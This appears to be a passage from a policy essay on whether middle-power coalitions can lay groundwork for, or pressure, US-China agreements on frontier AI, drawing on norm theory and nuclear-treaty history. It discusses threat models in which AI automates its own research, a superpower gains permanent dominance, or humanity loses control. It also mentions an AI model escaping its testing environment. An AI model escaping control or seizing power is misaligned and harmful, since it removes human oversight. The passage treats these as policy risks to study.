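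The United States needs chip-making machines and memory from some of the likely partners. However, American companies can buy these without their government signing anything, and Brookings advises against using the supplies to apply pressure. Much of what a coalition produces would also be available to outsiders. American officials could read the Paris Call's repository of test results without joining, which makes the repository more useful as groundwork for a wider agreement but gives the United States less reason to become a member.

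Market access might be a better inducement. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers require testing before release and independent audits as a condition of access to their combined markets. A company that sells in twenty countries would rather pass one test than twenty, and might ask Washington to recognise the common one. The company would benefit first, though, and the proposal relies as much on pressure as on preparing for a wider agreement.

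The US government has so far shown little interest in joining. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September. In February the United States and China had both declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

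Washington may also make it harder for other states to join coalitions. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. Under the draft, they could not belong to both Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China founded with 28 other countries in July, and The Jerusalem Post describes the aim as starving China of resources. But as Brookings notes, the draft never names China, and the wording is broad enough to cover groups unconnected to it. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the new organisation, and also signed the Call for Control. It is not known whether the State Department sent the letter.

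China might be easier to bring in, and some advocates would start there. Franklin (2026), in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that middle powers agree on safeguards with China first. He thought the rift between Europe and the United States gave Beijing less reason to treat European governments as American proxies. He argued that an agreement including China would show American companies that safety rules need not make them less competitive, and that a president after Trump, keen to repair relations, might then sign. Franklin called part of this reasoning "admittedly optimistic". He also expected little US-China cooperation on AI under Trump, but three months later the two governments agreed to talk. They are now negotiating with each other before either has accepted a coalition's rules, so China needs the middle powers less as partners than it did when he wrote.

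Chinese state media have given the idea of groundwork qualified support. Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* holds that dialogue between the major powers and regional cooperation can complement each other, but warns that regional rules could become market barriers if they are too strict. This is roughly the position of D in the example, which is happy to see a group form as long as the test is short.

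### How a rule becomes normal

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom treat what states want as more or less given, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, explain how it can change. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describe its three-stage life cycle.

During emergence, people with strong convictions, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states. They need an organisation to work from, and usually have to get the norm into international rules, which settle what counts as a violation, before it can spread. Once enough states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Governments then adopt it without much pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to fit in with their peers, or want to be well regarded. In the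 final stage, internalisation, hardly anyone debates the norm any more, as is now the case with women's right to vote.

Women's suffrage is also the best evidence for the pattern. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from studies like this that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have accepted it. Norms on frontier AI are far from that threshold, which is about 65 UN members. The Call for Control began with twenty states, and more than thirty leaders had endorsed it by late October.

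Which states adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink think a cascade needs the support of some "critical" states, meaning states without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Britain and France were critical to the landmine norm because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A cascade can go ahead without every critical state, as the landmine cascade did when the United States refused to sign the treaty.

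This allowance is less helpful for AI. The obvious critical states for a rule on training frontier models are the United States and China, so a cascade that included only some of the critical states would include just one. If that one were China, three-quarters of the world's AI computing power would still be outside the cascade, according to the Paris Peace Forum's figures. A narrower rule could have other critical states. For example, a rule on who may buy the machines that make advanced chips would need the Netherlands, which signed the Call, and Japan, which did not.

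Margarita Petrova argues from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, if campaigners and leading states organise around that opposition. She disputes the idea that new norms either need great powers behind them or have to succeed in spite of them. Organising this way might get a coalition past 65 members, but it would not by itself make the largest developers change what they do.

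Finnemore and Sikkink also admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip, and many norms never do. The campaign against alcohol failed, even though it involved many of the same people as the campaign for women's suffrage. Norms spread more easily when they are clear and specific, and when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with a short chain between cause and effect. A landmine that maims a child fits this description well, but an AI model that escapes from its testing environment does not, or not yet. Campaigners against such models therefore have to work harder to explain what they want to prohibit, which is a reason to work on definitions early.

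### Advocates in Canada, Britain and India

The political argument for a coalition rests more on a feeling of having no say than on such theories. In June 2026, a week after the US government had shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, policy advisers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed adviser as saying that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser thought this "necessitates building a middle power coalition". Another said that people inside the American companies wanted "middle powers to step up to the plate" because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith.

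These are anonymous remarks from a meeting of people who already favoured regulation. Carney's own position was less clear. He had called on middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos in January, but one adviser complained that little had followed. In the week of the Ottawa meeting he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, as the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had proposed at the G7 summit. By October his AI minister, Evan Solomon, was in London calling for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI.

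RUSI's *Collaborative AI Governance* (2024) proposed a plan much like sequential admission, in which Britain and Canada would start together and then bring in other middle economies, such as the Netherlands, Australia, South Korea, New Zealand and Japan. Britain did not sign the Call for Control, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead on a global agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should coordinate the middle powers anyway. It describes the Call as a sign that they are "creating the tools and networks they need".

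India stayed outside both the Call and the US-China dialogue. The Tribune complains that the bilateral channel "does nothing to verify, standardise or include". Verification is missing because the two governments have promised only to talk and to notify each other. Inclusion matters to countries that will have to live with the results. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes them as choosing between proprietary American systems and open Chinese ones that they neither develop nor fully control. The Tribune advises India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" now, while the rivalry between Washington and Beijing still gives it some leverage. The Tribune considers neither the coalition's proposal nor the dialogue "sufficient alone".

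The Indian Express, another Indian newspaper, draws a more sceptical lesson from the UN's talks on cybersecurity. It notes that a group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms. It concludes that states can agree on such norms only if the main adversaries take part, and that a process this slow cannot keep up with AI. The slow pace is a problem for great-power agreements too, since the great powers took part throughout. The talks are also mildly encouraging about parallel negotiations, because the UN had two rival groups on the subject from 2018, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States, and in 2021 both reaffirmed the same eleven norms.

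### When preparation replaces the agreement

The main objection to groundwork is that governments may never get beyond it. A leader who has signed a declaration can tell voters that something is being done, and governments can then hold another meeting instead of making another commitment. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) calls the middle powers "a reluctant coalition", and reluctant governments are the most likely to settle for declarations and meetings. He insists that the middle powers must keep trying to bring the superpowers in.

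Coalitions also take up diplomats' time. Brookings devoted a whole panel discussion to the AI summits of summer 2026. Another summit followed in Paris in November, and Geneva will host one in June 2027. Estonia or Moldova probably has few diplomats who understand how to evaluate an AI model, and each can attend only one meeting at a time. There is little direct evidence of the damage this does, but it is reasonable to expect some.

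Most of this time and effort does not come out of great-power negotiations, however. Smaller states such as Estonia use their own officials, and a meeting in Helsinki takes up American and Chinese negotiators' time only if they attend. Coalition work is more likely to draw effort away from domestic regulation. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), which the head of the Future of Life Institute released three days after the Call, welcomed the leaders' appeals but asked every country to act at once. It called for licensing AI companies, liability for harm, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and the exclusion of companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements.

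National laws can also lay the groundwork for a wider agreement. Britain is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents. Its officials would have to define "serious incident", and they would then learn from the reports whether the definition works. A tested definition would be more useful to American and Chinese negotiators than another declaration, and they could use it without joining a coalition.

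The great powers could also do the groundwork themselves. Before the September summit, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* predicted that it would achieve little, but suggested that talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination later. If the incident channel's definitions develop through use, a coalition's draft may arrive too late to matter. Britain will have a chance to present a draft to the United States and China in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, to which both belong. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global safeguards, but only with both countries' support.

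## The case for coalitions as pressure on the great powers

A draft treaty is useful to the United States and China only if they want an agreement. People who favour pressure assume that they don't, and that smaller states will have to penalise them for refusing. The most detailed plan of this kind is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens. Leicht, its best-known critic, attributes it to ControlAI and Conjecture. ControlAI, where Amadori works, campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Conjecture is an AI safety company in London that Alfour co-founded.

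Behrens, who posts on the forum LessWrong as eva b, asks how a coalition can pressure other countries into joining a verification system that has few members. Behrens's plan has no inspection rules of its own and would use rules like those in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. That draft starts with the United States and China, whereas Behrens's plan would start without either and could be used against both.

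### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a companion paper by the same four authors, explains why they would go so far. It models what superpowers and middle powers would do if no international mechanism prevented dangerous AI development. Its central assumption is that AI will come to automate the main bottlenecks in AI research. The country whose systems are best at that research would then improve them fastest, so its lead would keep growing until it could overpower everyone else.

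Under that assumption the superpowers race, and the authors expect one of three outcomes: one superpower wins and permanently dominates the world, someone loses control of the technology and humanity dies out or permanently loses power, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks while it still can. An attack is more likely if progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide how far it has advanced.

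Middle powers can neither win this race nor stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding supplies, but the authors expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the authors call such deterrence "exceedingly shaky" because nobody would know exactly what would trigger a nuclear strike, and the threat allows no smaller penalty.

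A smaller state's remaining option is to back one superpower, a strategy called the Vassal's Wager. It succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence before its rivals, keeps control of it, avoids a major war, and then respects the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist. The overall chance of success can be low even if each condition is at least as likely as not. For example, if the chances of the four conditions, each given the ones before, were 50, 70, 70 and 80 per cent (invented figures), the wager would succeed about one time in five (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.2).

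Forethought's plan for helping the United States in return for guarantees is a version of this wager with better odds. In its second stage, middle powers would try to ensure that an American superintelligence refuses to crush them. That would raise the last of the four probabilities and leave the others roughly unchanged.

The case for pressure is much weaker if AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own development. The authors make no detailed forecast for that scenario, but they still expect new weapons, mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power. They also think middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage as foreign companies automated their economies. These are serious problems, but few governments would think they justified an embargo on the world's two largest economies.

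The model also assumes that the superpowers fear each other more than they fear losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The usual objection is that someone else will keep developing AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised it after researchers and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. It cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence a month earlier, with more than $53 billion of investment. But a leader who thought the winner would probably die along with everyone else would have no reason to race, so persuading leaders of that danger might achieve more than sanctions.

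### Trade restrictions and penalties

Once the agreement took effect, its members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. The chemical convention does bar its members from selling certain chemicals to non-members, but those chemicals were a minor part of world trade, which is no longer true of AI services.

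The agreement would define red lines for AI research outside the verification system and set further penalties for crossing each one. As the research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would all act at the same time, so that outsiders could predict the response and could not easily single out one member for blame.

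The most severe of these measures is force. The members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that any of them could claim a right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers attacks that have not begun. Even broad readings of the right would be hard to apply to a training run in a data centre.

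The Call for Control also mentions thresholds, but when an AI system crosses one, the institution it proposes would hold a meeting.

### Working out the 20 per cent trigger

The agreement would not take effect until its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, a government could show that it was willing to take part without paying for an embargo too small to work or immediately antagonising a superpower. The authors chose the figure because they thought a group of that size could exert real pressure and form without a superpower's sponsorship.

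The table applies the trigger to the twenty countries on the launch list that the President of Finland published. The shares use approximate 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates, not the latest IMF and UN releases. World GDP was about $117 trillion and world population about 8.2 billion, so the trigger required roughly $23.4 trillion in GDP and 1.65 billion people.

| Group | Share of world GDP (%) | Share of world population (%) | Trigger met? |
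|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 launch countries | 15 | 6 | No |
| Launch countries and the rest of the EU | 25 | 9 | No |
| The same, with Britain, Japan and South Korea | 34 | 12 | No |
| Launch countries and India | 19 | 24 | No, narrowly |
| Launch countries, India and Brazil | 21 | 26 | Yes |
| Launch countries, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Mexico | 21 | 22 | Yes |

The launch countries meet neither condition, but population is much the harder one for them. They produce about $18 trillion and have about 500 million people, so they need roughly 30 per cent more output and more than three times as many people. Adding rich countries would not close the population gap, because even with the whole EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea, the group would have only an eighth of the world's population. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted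 21 countries a day after the launch, and more than thirty leaders had signed by late October, but a few more countries of ordinary size would make little difference.

India makes by far the largest difference. Adding it alone would bring the group's population share above the threshold and leave the group about $1.2 trillion short on GDP, which Brazil, Indonesia or Japan could supply. If GDP is measured at purchasing-power parity, which gives India's output much more weight, adding India alone would probably meet both thresholds. Without India, the group would need at least five of the most populous countries outside the superpowers to meet the population threshold, and probably six to meet both.

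India could therefore demand large concessions in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a similar double threshold, and once the United States refused to ratify it, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. India signed neither the Call nor the Paris declaration, and it could use an invitation to join the coalition to get better terms from Washington.

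The population condition adds little economic pressure, since an embargo hurts in proportion to the trade it cuts off. The condition presumably makes the coalition harder to dismiss as a club of rich countries, which would matter to a group that claims the right to use force.

### How membership would grow

The authors expect the trade restrictions to bring in more members. Each country that joins enlarges the market inside the coalition and shrinks the one outside, so the next country has more to gain by joining. At some point, one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first. The last holdouts would then be isolated from nearly every other country.

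As a rough illustration, suppose complete isolation would do a superpower 100 points of harm, and a coalition can inflict a share of that harm equal to its share of world GDP. The launch countries together with India and Brazil could inflict 21 points. If the superpower values continuing to race at 30 points, it would stay out. Adding the other nineteen EU members would bring the total to about 31 points, just enough to outweigh the value of racing.

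Once one superpower joined the coalition, the other would be easier to persuade. The United States produces about 26 per cent of world output, China about 17 per cent, and the coalition 31 per cent. If China joined, the United States would face a coalition producing 48 per cent, and it would no longer have the rival that made racing seem necessary. If the United States joined instead, China would face a coalition producing 57 per cent.

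Now suppose superintelligence seems close, and the United States thinks racing is worth 80 points. All other countries together, including China, could impose a loss of only 74. The paper acknowledges that even full isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach, and that the coalition would probably need more extreme measures.

GDP is only a crude measure of how much pressure a country can apply, because a country that makes something irreplaceable has more leverage than its size suggests. But the companion paper predicts that the superpowers will replace such suppliers within several years, which is another reason to act early. The plan therefore works best while superintelligence is still some way off. Governments have the most leverage then, although they also have little reason yet to make the sacrifices that using it would require.

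### Picking off members one by one

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out to Amadori that the plan assumes its members will share the cost of retaliation, but the United States can pressure each of them separately. Suppose the coalition has 22 members, each of which gains 5 points by belonging, and the United States can do 44 points of damage. If it spread the damage evenly, each member would lose 2 points and stay, but a member threatened with all 44 would leave. The United States would not have had to carry out the threat, so it could make the same threat to the next member.

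Acting together gives Washington less reason to blame any one country, but Washington still decides which members to hurt. The members could share the damage only by compensating whoever was hit. In the example, the other 21 would each have to pay 2 points, which they could afford, but their parliaments would have to approve the money while a superpower was threatening to target them next. The threats can also be subtle. Brookings notes that American export rules already apply to some chip-making equipment produced in other countries.

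Amadori agreed that the objection was good and said the authors had not had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. In the example, a member would stay if it lost more than 39 points by leaving, but a government that expected to be caught between two such threats might never sign.

His other answer was that the members would have to believe in the danger. If a country's leaders think that superintelligence would at best leave the United States in permanent control of everyone, a trade deal will not tempt them to leave. This is a fair reply for those leaders, but the plan would need similar leaders in more than twenty countries, and they would have to keep winning elections. Leicht objects partly on these grounds, arguing that the strategy offers its members no off-ramps and large rewards for defecting, and that countries this different politically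 would never agree to it.

Defections would also matter because the coalition would begin with little leverage to spare. If Canada left a coalition of the launch countries plus India and Brazil, the remaining members' share of world GDP would fall to 19 per cent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not lapse just because its membership drops below the number needed for it to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. The treaty could therefore survive, but its members would have to maintain an embargo with less leverage than they had thought necessary.

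### The costs to members and the risk of war

The coalition could hurt its own companies first. If the United States and China stayed out, members would have to restrict their use of American and Chinese models, which are nearly all of the best ones. They might not have Mistral's either, since France did not sign the September Call. Leicht and Ball want middle powers to lead in adopting frontier AI, which would be nearly impossible under such restrictions. The burden would also be uneven, because the Netherlands would give up major exports of chip-making machines while Moldova would give up almost none.

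The authors argue in defence that the alternative is worse. Amadori has written that it is "extremely overdetermined that we all die" without a global ban. Someone who believes that would accept almost any economic cost, but a finance minister who puts the risk at one in a thousand would see the cost of losing the best AI models as far more certain than the benefit.

Leicht thinks that campaigns to constrain the United States from outside backfire there. He expects that this proposal, if it became prominent, would also alienate middle-power governments, because it asks them to sacrifice their national interests. But he calls the paper "admirably honest" and thinks it is right about how much coercion a ban would take. He also thinks that middle powers with a place in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development if the next few years go badly for them, even though doing so would be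 economically suicidal.

Escalation is the most serious danger. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney discusses an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks or even missiles to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone. The pressure plan would extend this option to countries far weaker than their target. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists war between major powers among the disasters that middle powers must hope to avoid, yet the plan accepts some risk of starting such a war. Amadori would be surprised if the coalition never had to use any of its penalties. In the worse scenarios, he expects embargoes to slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers build a military deterrent, which he thinks "has a good chance of being effective". The companion paper was much more pessimistic about nuclear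 threats from a single middle power. A coalition could make its red lines clearer and impose smaller penalties first, but if those failed, it too would have to choose between attacking a superpower and backing down.

Finally, the United States and China might unite against the coalition. Coe and Vaynman argue that Washington and Moscow did something similar when they colluded to keep nuclear weapons from other states. An embargo would give the United States and China a common interest in supplying each other with chips, machines and AI services. The plan relies on their rivalry to prevent this, since either could gain a large advantage by joining the coalition first. That incentive is strongest when relations are bad, so it is weaker while Trump and Xi are meeting several times a year. A public threat from twenty other governments would give the two countries another reason to cooperate.

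### Support for the plan

No government is known to have endorsed the plan. Signing the Call is not evidence of support for the plan, since the Call contains no explicit request for even a slowdown. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the two governments issued on 12 November, is about cooperation on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

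According to Amadori, more than 70 British politicians from several parties have called on their prime minister to lead an international agreement prohibiting superintelligent AI. This is a much milder request than an embargo on the United States. Alfour himself has written that it is hard to imagine any single G20 country leading such an effort now, although he thinks it was possible in the past.

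Amadori also describes a gentler way for smaller states to start the process. He argues that large institutions are often slow to take the initiative, so others could act first and the United States could take over the negotiations later. The coalition would then be preparing a great-power agreement more than forcing one, and it would have to let Washington lead.

None of this will probably happen without a shock first. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that the political economy of AI makes coordination close to impossible now, and that governments should prepare to act together after a crisis. A dormant agreement would suit that advice, because governments could sign it in calm times and other countries could join quickly after a disaster. But the text would show from the start whom the penalties targeted, and the United States could begin pressing the signatories long before they reached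 20 per cent.

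## When smaller states shaped treaties the great powers signed

It is easier to test whether smaller states can help prepare agreements between the great powers than whether they could win an embargo, because they have tried the former several times with nuclear and chemical weapons. Between 1963 and 1996, the United States and the Soviet Union (or Russia) signed five agreements to which smaller states had contributed a proposal, a draft or years of technical work. It is hard to judge what the great powers would have done without those contributions.

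### The test ban of 1963

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear testing in April 1954, a month after an American hydrogen bomb contaminated islanders near Bikini Atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes how a test ban then became a standing demand of the non-aligned countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban in October 1958, but the talks soon stalled over inspection.

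Underground explosions were the problem because they can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States and Britain wanted internationally staffed control posts, some on Soviet territory, and an agreed number of inspections each year. In November 1961 the Soviet government rejected international control of any kind. It called inspection a cover for espionage and said countries' own instruments could detect every test.

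In March 1962 the talks moved to a new eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, which the superpowers had agreed between themselves to set up. They gave seats to eight non-aligned countries, which a US State Department history lists as Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). On 16 April these eight proposed a compromise in a joint memorandum.

Under their plan, each country would watch for tests with its own stations, and governments might build new ones to fill gaps in coverage. The stations would report to an international commission of scientists. If the commission could not explain an event, it would consult the government concerned, which could then invite the commission to inspect the site.

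The eight states' memorandum did not make clear whether a government could refuse to invite inspectors. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Full Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962) records the dispute over this point. The Soviet government had accepted the memorandum within three days, on the understanding that an invitation was voluntary. Arthur Dean, the American delegate, argued that two of the memorandum's paragraphs, read together, obliged a government to invite inspectors. He summed up the Soviet reading as "You may come if we issue you an engraved invitation." But he acknowledged that, compared with earlier Western proposals, the plan gave national stations a larger role and the international commission a smaller one.

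In private the Americans were less interested. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, sent on 16 May 1962, says the delegates were discussing the memorandum "in guise of mere tentative explorations". They wanted to look serious without giving up any part of the American position. They also reported that the quarrel had deterred the eight from explaining what their own text meant. They warned that the tactic would fail if the Soviet Union turned the memorandum into a draft treaty, and advised Washington to relate any new proposal to it, "at least superficially". The eight therefore had some influence on how the United States presented its policy, if not on the policy itself.

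Burma's delegate went further in October, saying that the memorandum had "unfrozen the situation", according to the summary record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1249th Meeting* (1962), since the Soviet Union now accepted an international commission that might sometimes visit its territory, and the United States and Britain had moved towards national stations and fewer inspections. Burma was one of the eight, so its delegate had reason to overstate the memorandum's effect. American seismic research was also already pointing towards fewer inspections, independently of the memorandum.

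By this time both sides were offering a partial ban that left out underground tests, though the Soviet Union wanted countries to suspend those too while talks continued. Burma's delegate doubted that a partial ban would last. Ceylon's delegate argued that ending fallout was secondary, since the superpowers could continue the arms race underground. In November, 37 states asked the General Assembly for an end to atmospheric tests by 1 January 1963. They also asked for either a comprehensive treaty or a limited treaty combined with a pause in underground testing.

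The Cuban missile crisis, which came between those two debates, probably did more than either debate to bring about a treaty. When the Geneva committee stalled again in early 1963, the three nuclear powers arranged to meet in Moscow without the other members. They began on 15 July and initialled a treaty ten days later (Jacobson and Stein, 1966, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*). The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it did not create a commission, require inspections or pause underground testing.

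The three powers would probably have signed much the same treaty if the eight had never written their memorandum. The Eisenhower administration had offered a partial ban in 1960, and the treaty used none of the machinery the eight designed. Smaller states may have hastened the treaty by helping to keep fallout on the agenda, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the missile crisis or public anger in the United States and Britain. Ceylon's delegate was right about the arms race, though the partial ban lasted, contrary to what Burma's delegate had expected. Johnson thinks the treaty made disarmament harder because testing continued out of sight.

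### Ireland's formula and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland had more success with a simpler idea. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the UN that the nuclear powers should not supply nuclear weapons to other countries, and that other countries should not make them, while a suspension of testing lasted. The Wilson Center Digital Archive traces the exchange of promises in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to this proposal.

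The National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* reports that American diplomats at first opposed Ireland's initiative. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries and was considering ways to share them more widely within NATO, so the exact wording of the resolution Ireland put to the General Assembly in 1959 mattered. It envisaged that the nuclear powers would refrain from giving others *control* of nuclear weapons, and American weapons in Europe stayed under American control. Jacobson and Stein think the resolution was probably compatible with NATO's arrangements at the time. The Soviet Union complained that it was meaningless for the same reason.

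*The Aiken factor* (O'Driscoll, 2024) credits Aiken's persistence over the next two years, and the voting record supports this. The 1959 resolution passed by 70 to 0 with twelve abstentions, including France and the Soviet bloc. The next year's vote was 68 to 0 with 26 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, 1960). Bulgaria and other Soviet allies now voted in favour, while Belgium, a NATO member, abstained. In December 1961 the Assembly adopted a third resolution without opposition. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the Irish delegation got round French objections by arranging for approval by acclamation.

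O'Driscoll writes that Aiken's main difficulty had been persuading the United States and NATO, with which Ireland had most in common. Once he had done so, Ireland stayed out of the detailed talks because, according to an Irish cabinet memorandum in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the Geneva committee and the nuclear powers knew more about nuclear energy and had more at stake. Aiken still maintained that the 1961 resolution allowed NATO's nuclear sharing.

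The superpowers had their own reasons to take up the idea. Both had refused since the start of the nuclear age to hand over nuclear weapons, but that policy was weakening by the end of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union promised to help China get them (Selezneva, 2025, *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*). China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty in 1965, building on the Irish distinction between states with nuclear weapons and states without. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the Geneva committee. An American paper in the National Security Archive records the hope that identical texts would also head off pressure for an interim report from the committee, so joint drafting helped the two powers keep control of the negotiation.

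The other members disliked these drafts, which would have barred them from having nuclear weapons while requiring very little of the states that already had them. India and Sweden had wanted measures that would affect the nuclear powers' own arsenals, and several states wanted the treaty to include a complete test ban or an end to producing material for bombs. In January 1968 the superpowers submitted revised drafts, again identical, that met some of these complaints. By the time the treaty reached the General Assembly that spring, it had stronger language on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, articles on peaceful nuclear explosions and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and Article VI, on disarmament.

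Article VI would not have existed without pressure from states without nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a research briefing on the negotiating record. Mexico proposed the article and wrote the first draft, and Sweden suggested the explicit reference to nuclear disarmament. Mexico then sought more changes during the final debate in New York. American diplomats tried to prevent these but only partly succeeded, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

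Article VI probably changed more than Ireland's formula did. After the Chinese test, Washington and Moscow would very likely have agreed on some way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even without Ireland, since the collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe served them both. The whole General Assembly had already endorsed Ireland's formula, and it didn't require NATO to change anything. This may have saved the superpowers some argument, but they still needed more than six years to turn the formula into a treaty. Neither superpower wanted Article VI, and nobody has suggested that they would have written it themselves.

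But Article VI is also weak. It obliges the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" but sets no deadline for disarmament. The test ban that many states had asked for appears only as an aspiration in the preamble. Governments still disagree about what the article requires, most recently over whether the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons fulfils it or undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Johnson concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly reflected the superpowers' strategic interests and did not really come out of a multilateral negotiation. That seems fair for the treaty as a whole, though it understates how unusual it was for Mexico and Sweden to get a disarmament clause from the superpowers during an arms race.

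### Joining by protocol

Mexico had also just played a central part in negotiating a treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America. States in the region signed it in February 1967 in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City. They promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and not to let anyone else store or deploy them on their territory, according to the Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*.

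These promises would have offered less protection if the nuclear powers had ignored them. A Latin American country could keep its own promise and still face the risk of a nuclear attack, or of warheads on a nearby French or U.S. island. But inviting the nuclear powers to negotiate as full members would have given each of them a chance to delay or weaken the treaty. The drafters instead added two protocols, which are separate agreements attached to a treaty that outside states can sign without becoming members.

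Protocol I extends the zone's rules to territories in the region held by four outside states, Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States. Nuclear powers that ratify Protocol II promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. Protocol II takes effect for each power on the day it ratifies, so none has to wait for the others.

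The great powers were slow to ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* shows that Britain ratified in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in January 1979, almost twelve years after the treaty opened for signature. France didn't ratify Protocol I until 1992. If the treaty had needed all these ratifications, it would have taken 25 years to enter into force.

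By default, the treaty would bind a member only when every state in the region had joined and every eligible outside state had ratified the protocols. Each member could waive these conditions for itself, and most did, which allowed the treaty to take effect in April 1968. Brazil, one of the first countries to suggest a zone, ratified without the waiver and was not bound until 1994. Argentina did not ratify until that year. Brazil and Argentina had the most advanced nuclear programmes in Latin America, so for a quarter of a century the zone did not fully bind the countries where it mattered most.

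No great power would have created the zone if the Latin American states had not, so in that sense they contributed more than the smaller states in any of the other cases. The concessions they won from the nuclear powers were more modest, though, because after the Cuban missile crisis none of the five had much wish to station nuclear weapons in Latin America or any plan to use them there.

Ten Southeast Asian countries negotiated a similar agreement, the Treaty of Bangkok, which opened for signature in December 1995 and took effect in 1997. Its protocol is more restrictive than the Latin American one, and no nuclear power signed it in the next quarter of a century. Both protocols prohibit the nuclear powers from using nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. The Bangkok protocol also prohibits them from using nuclear weapons against anyone from inside the zone, which includes the members'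 exclusive economic zones and can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. If the United States signed, an American submarine in those waters could not fire a nuclear missile even at a target on another continent. China had a different concern, which was that the zone overlaps with its claims in the South China Sea.

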